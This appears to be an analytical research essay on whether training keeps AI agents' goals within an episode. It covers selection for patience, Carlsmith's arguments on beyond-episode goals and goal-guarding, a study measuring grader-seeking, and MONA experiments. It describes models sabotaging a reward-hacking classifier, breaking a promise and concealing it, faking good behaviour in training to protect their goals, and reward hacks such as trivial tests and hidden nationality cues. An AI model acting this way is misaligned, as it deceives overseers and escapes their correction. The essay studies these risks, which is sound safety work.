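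Even so, most of this work explains only steep discounting, which is different from having a time limit. A remark by Robson and Samuelson comes closer: selection would favor a mutation that raised fertility even slightly at the cost of all survival after the last age of reproduction. A sharp cutoff in each individual's life can therefore persist under selection, as long as the individual has reproduced by then. A calendar deadline is less likely to persist, because if every descendant inherited a goal that ended on the same date, none of them would have a reason to reproduce after it.

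### Will long views eventually win?

Despite these reasons for impatience, the economist Robin Hanson expects selection to favor long views in the end. In *Evolution of Beliefs and Preferences* (2003), he reads Blume and Easley's work as suggesting that if selection shapes our descendants, they will not discount future consumption. Their theorem implies only that the most patient traders present will survive, other things being equal, and those traders might still discount heavily. Hanson's conclusion also requires that more patient types keep appearing.

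Robin Hanson makes a broader argument in *Long Views Are Coming*, an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that organisms, genes and cultures have always competed to control the distant future, but almost entirely through short-term behavior, because long-term planning is hard. Predators plan over part of a chase, and farmers had to learn to plan over a year. Today's organizations can manage modest plans over a few years but usually fail at much longer ones. If competition continues, he argues, it should eventually produce units that both care about the distant future and can plan for it, and these should come to dominate.

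Hanson mostly welcomes this, because he thinks the world now neglects its long-term future. His historical examples are mainly about planning horizons, but the case for longer goal horizons rests more on the economics of saving.

People and organizations today seem to save less than we would expect if long-sighted agents had won. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, another essay on Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that financial returns have long stayed well above economic growth rates. An organization with a long view could use those returns to buy future influence cheaply, so he asks why today's nations, religions and firms do not save more. Genes may still set human discount rates, as in Rogers's theory, or people may be too bad at long-term planning to be trusted with it. Hanson leans toward a third explanation, that cultures learn slowly and have found reliable long-term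 strategies in only a few areas, such as converting others to a religion. If he is right, selection could favor long views but act very slowly.

### Do these results apply to AI agents?

Software lacks some of the features that make living things impatient. A program can pass all of its code to a copy, while a parent passes only half of its genes to a child, and programs do not become less fertile with age. But if agents could copy themselves and their numbers were growing quickly, selection could still favor those that did so early. Blume and Easley warn against taking the biological comparison too far, since markets have no obvious equivalent of genetic inheritance. Developers do create a kind of inheritance when they copy a model's parameters, so selection among trained models is a separate question from selection in markets.

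In a market, selection changes how much each kind of agent owns, but not the agents' goals. If the company's longer-sighted repair agents became richer, the average horizon of its repair agents, weighted by wealth, would grow. An observer who measured only that average might wrongly conclude that the agents' goals had changed.

The savings argument also assumes that agents keep what they earn. If the repair agent receives a new budget every morning and returns what is left every night, saving 90 percent of it leaves the agent no richer the next day. The number of such agents depends on how many copies the company decides to run. Blume and Easley discuss a similar limitation in a model of noise traders, who trade on meaningless signals. The model takes the supply of these traders as given, so it cannot show whether they would survive. The economist Milton Friedman, who argued in 1953 that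 competition removes businesses that fail to maximize profits, likewise allowed that outside resources could keep a losing business alive.

A developer could provide those resources, and might do so because an agent with a short horizon has less reason to deceive its trainers. If the ratio of long-horizon to short-horizon agents would otherwise grow by a factor of 1.8 each period, the developer would have to remove about 44 percent of the long-horizon agents each period to hold it steady. If the ratio would grow by only 5 percent, removing about 5 percent of them would be enough. In either case, the developer must be able to identify the long-horizon agents, which is difficult when both kinds behave alike.

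The outcome also depends on how quickly wealth shifts between agents. In a slow market such as housing in a small city, Blume and Easley expect people to learn from each other faster than trade redistributes wealth, so learning largely determines how the market behaves. In developed financial markets the reverse may be true. By the same reasoning, if developers replace their agents every few months and the agents' wealth takes years to accumulate, the developers' choices will matter more than the agents' savings. Hanson proposes creating organizations with longer views by releasing some of them from "tight human controls" and letting selection act on them. He admits that the prospect of powerful entities with preferences unlike those of living people gives him pause.

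Developers also compete with each other, and might give up short-horizon agents if long-horizon agents made their owners richer. But a patient company doesn't necessarily need patient agents. It can pay the repair agent before Friday and keep whatever the repairs earn afterwards, much as the patient buyer kept the asset's later payments. It can also tell a short-horizon agent how much to save, since market selection depends on how much an agent saves, whatever its motive.

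A company using time-limited agents is at a disadvantage when it cannot tell in time whether their work will last. It will then accept sloppy patches, while a rival whose agents cared about next year's results and wanted the rival to do well would get clean ones without having to check. Competition would therefore put the most pressure on developers to adopt long-horizon agents for the work they find hardest to supervise.

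## Does ordinary training keep a goal inside the episode?

A developer that prefers agents with short horizons still has to produce them by training, and their goals have to stay short as training continues. The main reason to expect the goals to stay short is that training updates depend only on what happens within the episode. Suppose the repair agent, whose sloppy patch gains one point today and loses ten tomorrow, has come to care about tomorrow's score. It normally patches cleanly and gives up a point. But training algorithms make agents vary their actions, so it occasionally leaves a sloppy patch and scores one point higher. The algorithm then makes sloppy patches more likely. The ten lost points never count against the patch because they fall in another episode. After enough updates, the agent behaves as if it cared only about today.

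If the agent leaves a sloppy patch with probability p, a basic policy-gradient update changes the log-odds of that choice, on average, in proportion to p(1 − p) times the difference the patch makes to the reward the algorithm counts. At p = 0.5, if the episode ends tonight, this product is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, which favors sloppy patches. If the episode also includes tomorrow's reward at full value, the product is 0.25 × (1 − 10) = −2.25, so the pressure is nine times as strong and in the opposite direction.

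Carlsmith considers a similar case, in which an agent can each day either take 1 point or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Taking the point earns 1 more point today regardless of what yesterday's agent did, so every day's update favors taking it. He reports that simple agents trained with basic policy gradients learn to take the point, though some other algorithms can produce agents that give points to the next day's agent.

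He remains unsure whether training might reinforce generosity if generous agents receive more gifts. An agent that starts the day with a gift of 10 points scores better than expected, so the update reinforces whatever it did that day. This effect averages out if the agent's choice today is independent of the choice that produced today's gift, because the gift then leaves the balance between the two actions unchanged. It might not average out if something links the two choices, such as notes the agent leaves for itself.

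### Can training get stuck with a far-sighted agent?

Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, improves a model through many small changes to its parameters. It can therefore get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change lowers the reward even though some larger change would raise it. If far-sighted agents were at local optima, training could leave them far-sighted. But a model probably has parameters that affect how much weight it gives to later episodes. Lowering that weight slightly should never reduce the reward on the current episode and will often increase it, so training should keep lowering the weight.

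A variation on the repair agent shows how this might work. Suppose a sloppy patch always gains 1 point today, but the damage it does tomorrow depends on the job and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 points. An agent that gives weight w to tomorrow's points will patch cleanly whenever w times the damage is more than 1.

| Weight on tomorrow's points | Share of jobs patched cleanly | Average points lost today per job |
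|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 |

Every reduction in the weight from 1 down to 0.1 raises today's score, so training keeps lowering it. Below 0.1, the agent already leaves a sloppy patch every time, so reducing the weight further gains nothing. Training could therefore leave the agent with a weight of 0.05, which would not affect its behavior until it met a job where a sloppy patch would do more than 20 points of damage.

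Training may not be able to lower this weight separately, however. An agent whose episodes have many steps needs some foresight to do well within them, and it may have learned a single rule, such as discounting by 0.9 for every step of delay. Standard algorithms stop counting reward at the end of the episode and have no second discount factor that applies between episodes. If the world carries on after the episode ends, as it does for an agent working on real software, the agent may most naturally generalize by continuing to apply its usual rule. On the last step of today's job, it would then count the first reward of tomorrow's job at 0.9 of its value.

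Making such an agent less patient in general would also make it worse at its current task. To remove only the unwanted foresight, training has to teach the agent where the task ends, and it can do so only if planning past that point sometimes lowers the agent's reward. The objection is weaker for a system that gives one answer per episode, because that system has no later steps in the episode to plan for.

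### When both goals earn the same reward

Most common training algorithms are known to converge, at least roughly, on behavior that maximizes reward within each episode, but this does not determine which goal produces the behavior. Carlsmith's gold-coin model could earn the same reward whether its goal was to get coins over ten minutes or over all time, and training updates cannot select between goals that always lead to the same actions.

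Carlsmith describes how a model might come to have the wider goal. Early in training, it may lack situational awareness, the understanding that it is a model in a training process. If it does not know that other episodes exist, it has no need to exclude them from its goal. Or it may know about them but rarely get a chance to give up coins now for coins later. The wider goal could even earn slightly more reward if it is simpler and leaves the model more capacity for finding coins.

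Goals may also lack time limits by default. A model trained on math problems could easily learn to want the problem in front of it solved. Even if it has only five minutes for each problem, it need not stop caring about the answer after that. Carlsmith points out that training would penalize this goal if it led the model to spend its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century. But a model that thought its own work was the best way to get the problem solved would work on it and get full marks.

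But a goal can stay inside the episode without an explicit time limit. A model might want its answers to be honest and not care what happens as a result. Such a model would not make sacrifices for later episodes.

Even a model that learns a time limit may measure it in the wrong units. The episode ends at a certain point in calendar time, but a model is more likely to track steps in a simulation, or the text it has read and written. Carlsmith imagines an assistant that learns to finish its tasks within 100 clicks or keystrokes. In training, 100 clicks might take a minute, but in an office where the assistant waits for replies, they could take a week. He thinks this uncertainty makes goals that extend past the episode more likely.

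Training can also fail to determine whether a goal is narrower than the episode. Developers of language models commonly give a single reward at the end, which reinforces every action in the episode equally. Redwood Research notes that an agent that cares only about the reinforcement of its current action will then behave the same as one that cares about reward on the whole episode. The two will behave differently only if some detail of the training reinforces different actions by different standards, as in algorithms that cap the size of the update for each action separately.

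Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what determines an agent's goal when the reward does not. They used small agents that moved through mazes and earned reward by reaching an object with a particular shape and color, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one object each, and another 96 on one object followed by a second. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first, a choice that the training had not determined.

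The choices were nonetheless fairly consistent. A score for each object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the more common choice in about 90 percent of the held-out pairs. Shape generally influenced the agents more than color. Agents trained in two stages still valued features of their first object after the second stage, even when the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned to value the new object's other feature much less than they otherwise would have.

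None of these mazes let an agent give up reward in one episode for reward in another, so the experiment did not measure goal horizons. But if larger models behave similarly, the order of their training will matter, because a model that learned a goal with no time limit early in training could keep it through later stages that never penalized it.

A model with a wider goal may spend time looking for ways to influence the future, which earns it no reward. Training that penalizes long reasoning would therefore favor a model whose goal stays inside the episode. Redwood Research makes a related argument about a model that pursues reward only as a means to a long-term goal. Such a model needs some mechanism for checking whether reward is still the best means, and if the answer in training is always yes, it might lose that mechanism. How much this matters depends on how much extra thinking the model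 does, which may be little if it has settled on a policy of doing well in training.

### Training against beyond-episode goals

Developers can make the goals conflict on purpose. Carlsmith proposes offering the model a chance to give up coins in the current episode for more coins later, and training it to refuse. Suppose the model can pick up 5 coins now or pull a lever that releases 100 coins next week, and the reward counts only coins picked up now. A model that wants coins over all time will pull the lever and earn no reward. Training will then weaken whatever made it pull the lever, including its interest in next week's coins. Carlsmith calls this a form of adversarial training, in which developers look for situations that bring out a fault and then train against it.

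He expects it to work best before the model has situational awareness. A model that understands its training may realize that pulling the lever will cause the developers to change its goal. If its goal survives, it might expect a 2 percent chance of collecting 10,000 coins after training, worth 200 coins on average. Taking the 5 coins now then serves even its long-term goal better, since 5 + 200 is more than 100. Any chance above about 1 percent would be enough. This is goal-guarding, or behaving well in training to keep one's present goal from being changed. The model now gives the same answer as one that cares only about the current episode, so the test cannot distinguish them and reveals no difference in behavior for the updates to correct.

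Goal-guarding makes sense only if the model's goal extends past the end of training. Suppose the model cares about coins until the end of next week, but training will last another six months. It will never get to pursue that goal outside training, so it may as well pull the lever and collect the 100 coins. Adversarial training could therefore still remove goals that extend a little past the episode, even in a model that understands exactly what is happening. It would fail to remove goals that extend past the end of training, which are more dangerous.

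A model that tries to guard its goal may not succeed. It has to know what training rewards, work out what behavior will protect the goal, and carry out the plan without serious mistakes. For example, it could wrongly conclude that training is over and act on its real goal too early. Carlsmith adds that training continues to adjust a model that already performs well, and the adjustments may alter its goal along with its skills. This is especially likely if the goal consists of many habits and impulses that are hard to separate from the model's abilities. He also describes an objection from the researcher Katja Grace that once a model behaves well to serve a distant goal, the content of that goal no longer affects its behavior in training. The goal could then drift from one long-term aim to another, so the model would keep its long horizon but not its original goal.

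How thoroughly developers can train against beyond-episode goals also depends on what Carlsmith calls slack, which is how much training tolerates behavior that earns less than the maximum reward. With a lot of slack, a model that occasionally gave up a few coins for the future might never face enough pressure to change.

Training might even extend a goal beyond the episode, because a longer-term goal can lead to better-rewarded behavior. Carlsmith imagines a model that helps with scientific work but mainly wants to satisfy its curiosity during the episode, and pursuing that curiosity sometimes lowers its reward. Gradient descent could improve the model's performance by making it want to be helpful. It could also do so by extending the model's curiosity far into the future, so that the model would do whatever earned reward now in order to survive and explore later.

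For gradient descent to turn an episode-bounded goal into a longer-term one, each small step would have to raise the reward. Carlsmith doubts that it would. Making a model's curiosity extend slightly further into the future gives it no reason to protect itself if it still expects training to change its goal before the extra time is up. He compares the model to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. It is hard to think of a tiny change to the connections in the man's brain that would make him devote himself to the distant future. But Carlsmith does not rule this route out, because a large neural network can change in so many directions that intuitions about which paths exist are unreliable. People have relied on similar intuitions to argue, wrongly, that evolution could not produce eyes by small steps.

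### Whose reward does a reward-seeker want?

A model that already pursues reward for its own sake might want the reward that will reinforce its current actions, or it might want reward for a larger group that it regards as itself, such as all the copies that share its parameters. These two goals are unusually close because they differ only in what the model counts as "my reward". A change in what the model takes itself to be could turn either goal into the other.

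Before reinforcement learning begins, a model has learned from text in which people usually refer to an AI system by a single name, as though all its copies were one individual. Developers may then train it to have a consistent character. In its constitution for the Claude models, for example, Anthropic aims to give them a stable sense of identity and sets limits on behavior that apply to every copy. If a model gets the idea of seeking reward only after this, it may at first want reward for the whole model.

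Some evidence of this comes from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack, or exploit flaws in how its work was scored. They asked it to write the instructions for a classifier that would detect reward hacking and other worrying reasoning. The model considered how to weaken the classifier without being obvious about it, and wrote faulty instructions. Nobody was going to use the classifier on that episode, so weakening it could only help later copies or other models get away with reward hacking.

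A preference for reward beyond the episode would explain this behavior, but so would a general habit of undermining checks, which the model could have learned along with reward hacking. The researchers also built the model to show such behavior, though they used environments from real training. One transcript from such a model shows that reasoning beyond the episode can occur, but not how common it is or whether it would survive further training.

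Further training would penalize the wider goal whenever episodes affected each other. For instance, when developers score confessions of cheating as separate episodes, a model trained to pursue later reward might conceal its cheating to keep them from fixing the flaw it had exploited. It would then score badly on the confession. If several copies work on the same software and each is scored on its own part, a copy that stops to help the others will lose points. A model could also try to make future episodes easier by interfering with the program that scores them, influencing which tasks come next, or leaving clues. Even if these attempts raise later rewards, they take time in the current episode and might be penalized if a monitor notices them.

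Much current training offers few of these opportunities. When a model solves coding or math problems alone and an automatic check scores the answer, its episodes are largely isolated from each other, and a wider goal may survive because it never has an effect. This could change as developers train copies of a model to work together or debate each other, or continue training models while they are in use.

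Once episodes interact, training pressure could either narrow the model's goal or teach it to guard the wider one. Narrowing seems easier because the two goals are so close that a slight change in the model's idea of itself might be enough. A model with a weak sense of self would be particularly easy to change. The wider goal also exposes the model to more temptation than other long-term goals do. A model that wanted to fill the world with paperclips would know that it could not make any during training, so it would have no reason to take risks there. But a model that wants reward for all its copies can get some immediately by covering for another copy's cheating. Each time it does this, it loses reward on its own episode, and training becomes more likely to remove its wider goal.

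On the other hand, a reward-seeker is better prepared for goal-guarding than most models, because it already pays close attention to what its graders want and needs only a reason to look further ahead. If it learned the wider goal first, it may be able to defend that goal before training replaces it. A model with the wider goal would also try to pass the developers' tests to get deployed, whereas a model that wants reward only on the current episode gains nothing from a later deployment. Developers who discard models that fail these tests could therefore end up keeping the wider goal, which is a form of outer-loop selection.

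The short distance also makes the opposite change easy. If a model whose goal covers only the current episode begins to give very slight weight to other episodes, it will usually act as before and earn the same reward. Training therefore does not correct the change, and the model's goal gives it no reason to resist. The same small shifts could accumulate after deployment, for instance through notes that one copy leaves for another.

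One published estimate, based on these arguments, covers reward-seekers that developers might deploy in the near future. It gives a 55 percent probability that such a model wants reward only on the current episode and a 45 percent probability that it wants reward beyond the episode. The 45 percent consists of 25 percent for models that guard that wider goal and 20 percent for models that do not. The estimate assumes that the model is a reward-seeker and does not address how likely that is.

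These numbers are tentative judgments, and no experiment has measured the share of reward-seekers with each goal. They are based on the expectation that near-future models will be poor at guarding their goals and easily led to change how they see themselves, and that some of their training episodes will interact. They also reflect the fact that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, has occasionally expressed concern about a conversation ending, as if it identified with that one conversation and not with every copy of the model. Someone who expected developers to keep training episodes isolated could accept every argument above and still give the wider goal much better odds.

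### How much do models care about their graders?

Researchers have measured whether training makes a model more responsive to reward, which is a separate question from how far ahead the model wants reward. This is hard to measure because a model that wants to please its grader (the automated process that scores its work) usually behaves like one that wants to do what its developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

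The researchers did this by training models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that treated a false claim as true. Putting the claim in the model's instructions would not have worked as well, because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognize a test. The documents described only what people or graders preferred and never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so that the model could not just imitate what it read.

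A single false belief would still have been ambiguous. Suppose a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and begins to use them more often. It might want to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave each model two opposing beliefs, for example that the grader prefers list comprehensions while users prefer ordinary loops. They trained a second copy with the preferences reversed, and compared how often the two copies used list comprehensions:

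grader gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, and one that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points. To check the method, the researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public parameters, to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. In most tests, the method identified whom each version had learned to please, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of the four sets of tests.

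Højmark and colleagues then studied four checkpoints (saved copies) from different stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run trained capabilities and included no safety training. They compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law in all six pairings. With three features of coding style and two directions for each pairing, they trained 36 models per checkpoint, or 144 in all.

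Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader more than earlier ones did. Their preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so they had not simply become more responsive to any preference they read about. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involved keeping a promise, but smaller and less certain on two other sets of tasks.

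The researchers also used the promise task to test honesty, a more serious matter than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but then could not finish its work without it. They taught one copy that the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and taught another copy the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
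|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests on the code, and it made the promise and broke it without telling anyone. The researchers chose this transcript for its clarity, so it may not be typical.

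They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. After this training, the average grader gap for list comprehensions rose from 33 points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents had not mentioned the tricks these models had learned, which suggests that at least the trained gpt-oss-120b had acquired a more general goal of satisfying graders.

All the evidence about changes over training comes from one run of one model, and mostly from short programming tasks. Teaching a model false beliefs might also change it in other ways, and models did not always recall the beliefs while working. These problems make the exact size of each gap uncertain, but they do not easily explain why the gaps grew specifically when the grader was involved.

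The study provides little evidence about whether the models' goals extended beyond the episode. The late checkpoint would break its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, whether it wanted only a high score on the promise task, wanted high scores for every copy of itself, or wanted to avoid changes to some quite different goal. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not distinguish models that want reward for its own sake from models that want it as a means to something else. The late checkpoint's large gap is therefore compatible with an episode-bounded goal and with long-term goals, however ambitious.

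A variation of the method could test for the difference. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that a choice lowers its own score but raises the scores of other copies, and teach a second copy that the choice lowers its own score without affecting the others. A model whose goal is limited to its own episode should avoid the choice in both cases. If the first copy made the choice more often, the model would appear to be pursuing something beyond its own episode, either reward for the other copies or an advantage it expected from their success. Finding no difference would be uninformative, because a model that was guarding its goal might notice the test and avoid the choice anyway.

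Redwood Research suggests a different approach, which it calls an honest test. Developers truthfully offer a model complete control over its own training in an isolated environment and watch what it does. A model that wants only reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers will then not deploy it. A model with plans for its deployment would have a reason to hold back. The test depends on the model believing the offer, and a model might reasonably suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train it to behave differently. If developers trained against the behavior they saw, they might only teach the model to distrust the next offer.

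## Does rewarding foresight lengthen what an agent cares about?

Short-sighted rewards may keep an agent's goal short, but developers often want agents that work toward results months away. Carlsmith expects them to have incentives to train for long horizons on purpose. Suppose a company wants an agent to manage a shop, and on the first trading day of January the agent has these options:

| Choice | Profit today | Rest of this year | Later years |
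|---|---|---|---|
| Raise prices | +10 | −40 | 0 |
| Train the staff | −5 | +30 | 0 |
| Renovate | −5 | −20 | +200 |

An agent that cared only about today would raise prices. One that cared about this year would train the staff and make 25, and one that cared about the shop's whole future would renovate and make 175.

If the company scores the agent each night on that day's profit, training will favor raising prices. If the company wants the agent to train staff, it has to reward foresight. It could wait until the year is over and reward the year's profit. It could ask a forecaster each evening to estimate the year's profit, and use the estimate as the reward. Or it could use the estimate for now and correct the reward once the actual profit is known.

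| Reward | What can affect the training update | End of the incentivized episode |
|---|---|---|
| Today's profit | Today's sales | Tonight |
| The year's profit | Everything up to December 31 | December 31 |
| A forecast of the year's profit | Whatever the forecaster learns by this evening | Tonight |
| A forecast, corrected later | Everything up to the last correction | The last correction |

An accurate forecaster would give the three choices scores of −30, 25 and −25, the same scores the company would otherwise wait a year to find out. The agent could therefore learn to choose staff training whether its episodes last a day or a year.

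### Longer episodes

If the company rewards the year's profit, even an agent that cares only about its current episode will care about a whole year, which leaves more time in which seizing control of its reward could benefit it.

A year-long episode does not directly push the agent to care about the following year, though. Renovating scores 50 points less than training the staff, so the updates discourage renovating. Carlsmith's basic argument against beyond-episode goals therefore applies equally to five-minute and year-long episodes. He adds that a month is still very different from a trillion years.

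He nevertheless thinks longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. His most concrete reason is that longer episodes teach habits of thought that a schemer may need. A model may pursue its goals through a messy collection of rules of thumb and patterns of attention, with no general-purpose planner that can simply take on a new goal. To become a schemer, such a model would need many forward-looking habits as well as a distant goal. A shop manager trained on yearly profit would already have some of these habits, such as predicting in January what customers will want in autumn. Carlsmith also suggests, more speculatively, that a model trained on longer episodes may think more often about what lies beyond them, as when a manager planning for December probably notices that the lease runs out in March, and that this would give the model more things it could come to care about.

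Carlsmith also has a "very hazy" intuition that a model trained to care about a month or a year is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes. He does not know how to justify it. He sees no clear sense in which "five minutes" is simpler than "a month", which weakens the argument that a longer limit is easier to drop because it is more complicated.

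The argument from habits is mostly about ability. A manager could be very good at thinking about next year and still have a goal that ends on December 31. But if its goal later extended past that date, the manager would already have the skills to pursue it.

Waiting for results is also slow. A company that ran a thousand shops at once could collect a thousand results a year, but it would need another year to see how the updated agent performed. Carlsmith thinks this problem may push developers away from simple training methods, toward agents that are built from trained components but not trained directly on the long-term goals users give them. Developers who keep using simple methods will have to reward predictions instead of results.

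### Rewarding predicted results

An agent that the forecaster scores each evening may learn to want a high score that night, and consider the coming year only because the score depends on the forecast. It may instead learn to want the year's profit for its own sake. Both agents train the staff, but the second has a beyond-episode goal because it wants profit that comes after its episode ends on the first evening.

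Carlsmith observes that developers who hope for the second agent are, in a sense, trying to cause goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal other than the one its reward specifies. They want the agent to care about the year even though its reward depends only on tonight's estimate. They might succeed, or they might get an agent that tries to impress the forecaster instead.

If they succeed, the agent may have little to gain from scheming. Carlsmith compares the agent to an employee whose supervisor is very good at judging what will lead to long-term profit and is hard to manipulate. An employee who just works for long-term profit will do as well in performance reviews as one who studies the supervisor, and perhaps better, since studying the supervisor takes time away from work.

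He still sees a risk. Like long episodes, this training directs the model's thinking toward the future, but how far depends on the question the forecaster answers, not on the length of the episode. A forecaster of this year's profit gives the renovation −25, which discourages goals that extend into next year. A forecaster of the shop's "long-term success" would give the renovation a high score, and would probably score an agent that cared about the next ten years the same as one that cared about the next thousand.

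Predictions may also be worse than results at distinguishing between goals. A forecaster might correctly expect the shop to do well over three years but fail to see that its success will do great harm to its neighbors. A reward given after three years could take both into account. Carlsmith worries that developers could accidentally instill a dangerous long-term goal because they cannot tell it apart from the one they wanted. For instance, they might rely on a model's commitment to honesty to keep it from scheming, without being able to check that the model had learned that commitment.

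### Correcting rewards later

The company would discover some of these mistakes if it later corrected its scores against the accounts. Because policy-gradient updates are proportional to the reward, a second update can make up for an error in the first. Suppose the forecaster scores the price rise at 8 based on the first day's sales. When the accounts show −30, the company applies a correction of −38, and the two updates add up to −30, as if it had waited. The match is only approximate, because the agent will have changed between the updates and may have raised prices many more times because of the mistaken 8. But December's losses now affect training, so the episode lasts a year even though the agent got its first score within hours.

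Developers could correct scores only to punish serious misconduct, or they could correct every score. Correcting every score would help a model learn long-range planning without slowing its training, so this practice may well become common. Developers who describe their episodes as an hour long could then be training on consequences that take months to appear.

An agent that wants a high final score would have a reason to hide its bad decisions until the last correction. If the company revises scores indefinitely, the agent can't know when the last correction will come, and it may come to want reward at any future date. Redwood Research mentions a speculative extreme case in which models behave like schemers because they expect future AI systems to take over and reward them retroactively for helping.

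### How MONA combines short training with long foresight

Farquhar and colleagues propose a method that rewards foresight while deliberately keeping the episode short. They call it myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. In place of the later rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning adds to the immediate one, MONA uses an overseer's opinion:

r(MONA) = r(immediate) + r(approval)

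The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. Training the staff costs the shop 5 today, and an overseer who expects it to bring in 30 over the rest of the year would give it an approval of 30, for a total reward of 25. To train a neural network this way, the researchers record its behavior as usual, split the recording into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and update the network on each step separately.

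This resembles the scheme with the forecaster, but the overseer's approval must not depend on what an action actually led to. The overseer may still predict what the action will lead to.

The method targets multi-step reward hacks, in which several steps together earn a reward that they would not earn separately. Say the shop manager switches on Monday to a stock-keeping system that cannot detect missing goods, and on Tuesday records the missing goods as sold. If the company rewards the week's recorded profit, ordinary training will reinforce both steps. Under MONA, the only reward for Monday's step is the overseer's rating of it on Monday. David Lindner, who worked on MONA at Google DeepMind, told Filan (2025) in a podcast interview that the overseer does not need to recognize the trick. The preparations will often just look strange, and an overseer who prefers the normal way of working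 will score them lower.

### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. The two methods used the same rewards in each environment and differed only in whether later rewards counted toward earlier steps.

In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a solution, and it earned reward when the solution passed those tests. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its solution returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

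In the second, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while income and expenses predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is about what the MONA model scored. The ordinarily trained model scored higher by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, making English applicants' finances sound worse than those of otherwise identical Welsh applicants.

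In the third environment, Camera Dropbox, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole on a small grid. It could earn more by blocking a camera with a box and then pushing two boxes into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original team's published data that ordinarily trained agents used this trick 91.5 percent of the time. Agents trained with MONA never did, and they completed the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time.

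Farquhar and colleagues also used MONA to train an agent that had already learned to always block the camera, and it stopped doing so. This result bears most directly on time horizons, because the agent had been preparing for a later reward and stopped when that reward no longer counted. But a small network moving boxes on a grid is a poor guide to the goals a language model would develop.

Filan questioned the programming result because trivial tests are still correct. If the judge rewards only correctness, MONA gives the model no reason to prefer better tests. Lindner replied that the judge, also a language model, probably favored thorough tests without being told to, and that the model was not inclined to write trivial ones anyway. MONA removes the reward for preparing a trick, but whether it also penalizes the preparation depends on the overseer. For the same reason, a model that already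 cared about next year could keep caring about it throughout MONA training, as long as this never lowered its approval.

### Does the problem move to the overseer?

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval for each action exactly equals the reward that the best policy would go on to collect. In principle, then, MONA can match ordinary training. But if the reward is flawed, the best policy for earning it includes reward hacks. MONA therefore protects against hacks only where the overseer's approval differs from the reward the agent would actually get.

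The loan application experiment showed this. A frozen model, one that no longer learned, made a decision from each summary, and the resulting reward served as the approval. The hack returned, as the model in training learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen model toward the right answer.

A forecaster could cause the same problem in the shop. Suppose the new stock-keeping system will raise recorded profit by 20 because it lets the agent count missing goods as sold. An overseer will not reward the change if they don't foresee the increase, or if they foresee it and understand the reason. But in a prediction market, where traders bet on the recorded profit, anyone who spots the trick can make money by betting on the increase without telling the company why. Those bets raise the forecast, and the agent earns approval for the first step of the hack.

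Filan describes the dangerous overseer as one in this middle position, who can predict the high reward but not what is wrong with it. Lindner agrees that a prediction market could end up there, but thinks most overseers would either fail to predict the reward or see the problem. Filan's other example is an agent that sets up a company or a program to pursue some target. An overseer might be confident that it will hit the target without knowing how.

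He also raised with Lindner an objection that the researcher Richard Ngo made in 2020. People often judge something by imagining what it will lead to, so an agent could gain approval by planning for outcomes they will wrongly like. For example, an overseer might approve the first paragraph of a book because it seems likely to sell well, without realizing that the book will turn into propaganda for AI. Lindner accepts that such a strategy could earn the most approval even under MONA, but he doubts that an agent would learn it in training, because the agent would have to happen to try early steps that already earned more approval than honest work.

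MONA therefore moves part of the problem to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent still has an incentive to manipulate the approval for its current step, for instance by misleading a human rater. They consider this an improvement because deception within one step is usually easier to detect than a plan spread over many steps.

It is less clear whether the agent's goal stays short-term. MONA is the kind of training that worries Carlsmith, because it uses short episodes to reward actions for their expected long-term results. An agent that wanted the shop to prosper could earn as much approval as one that wanted only approval, and Farquhar and colleagues do not claim to rule this out.

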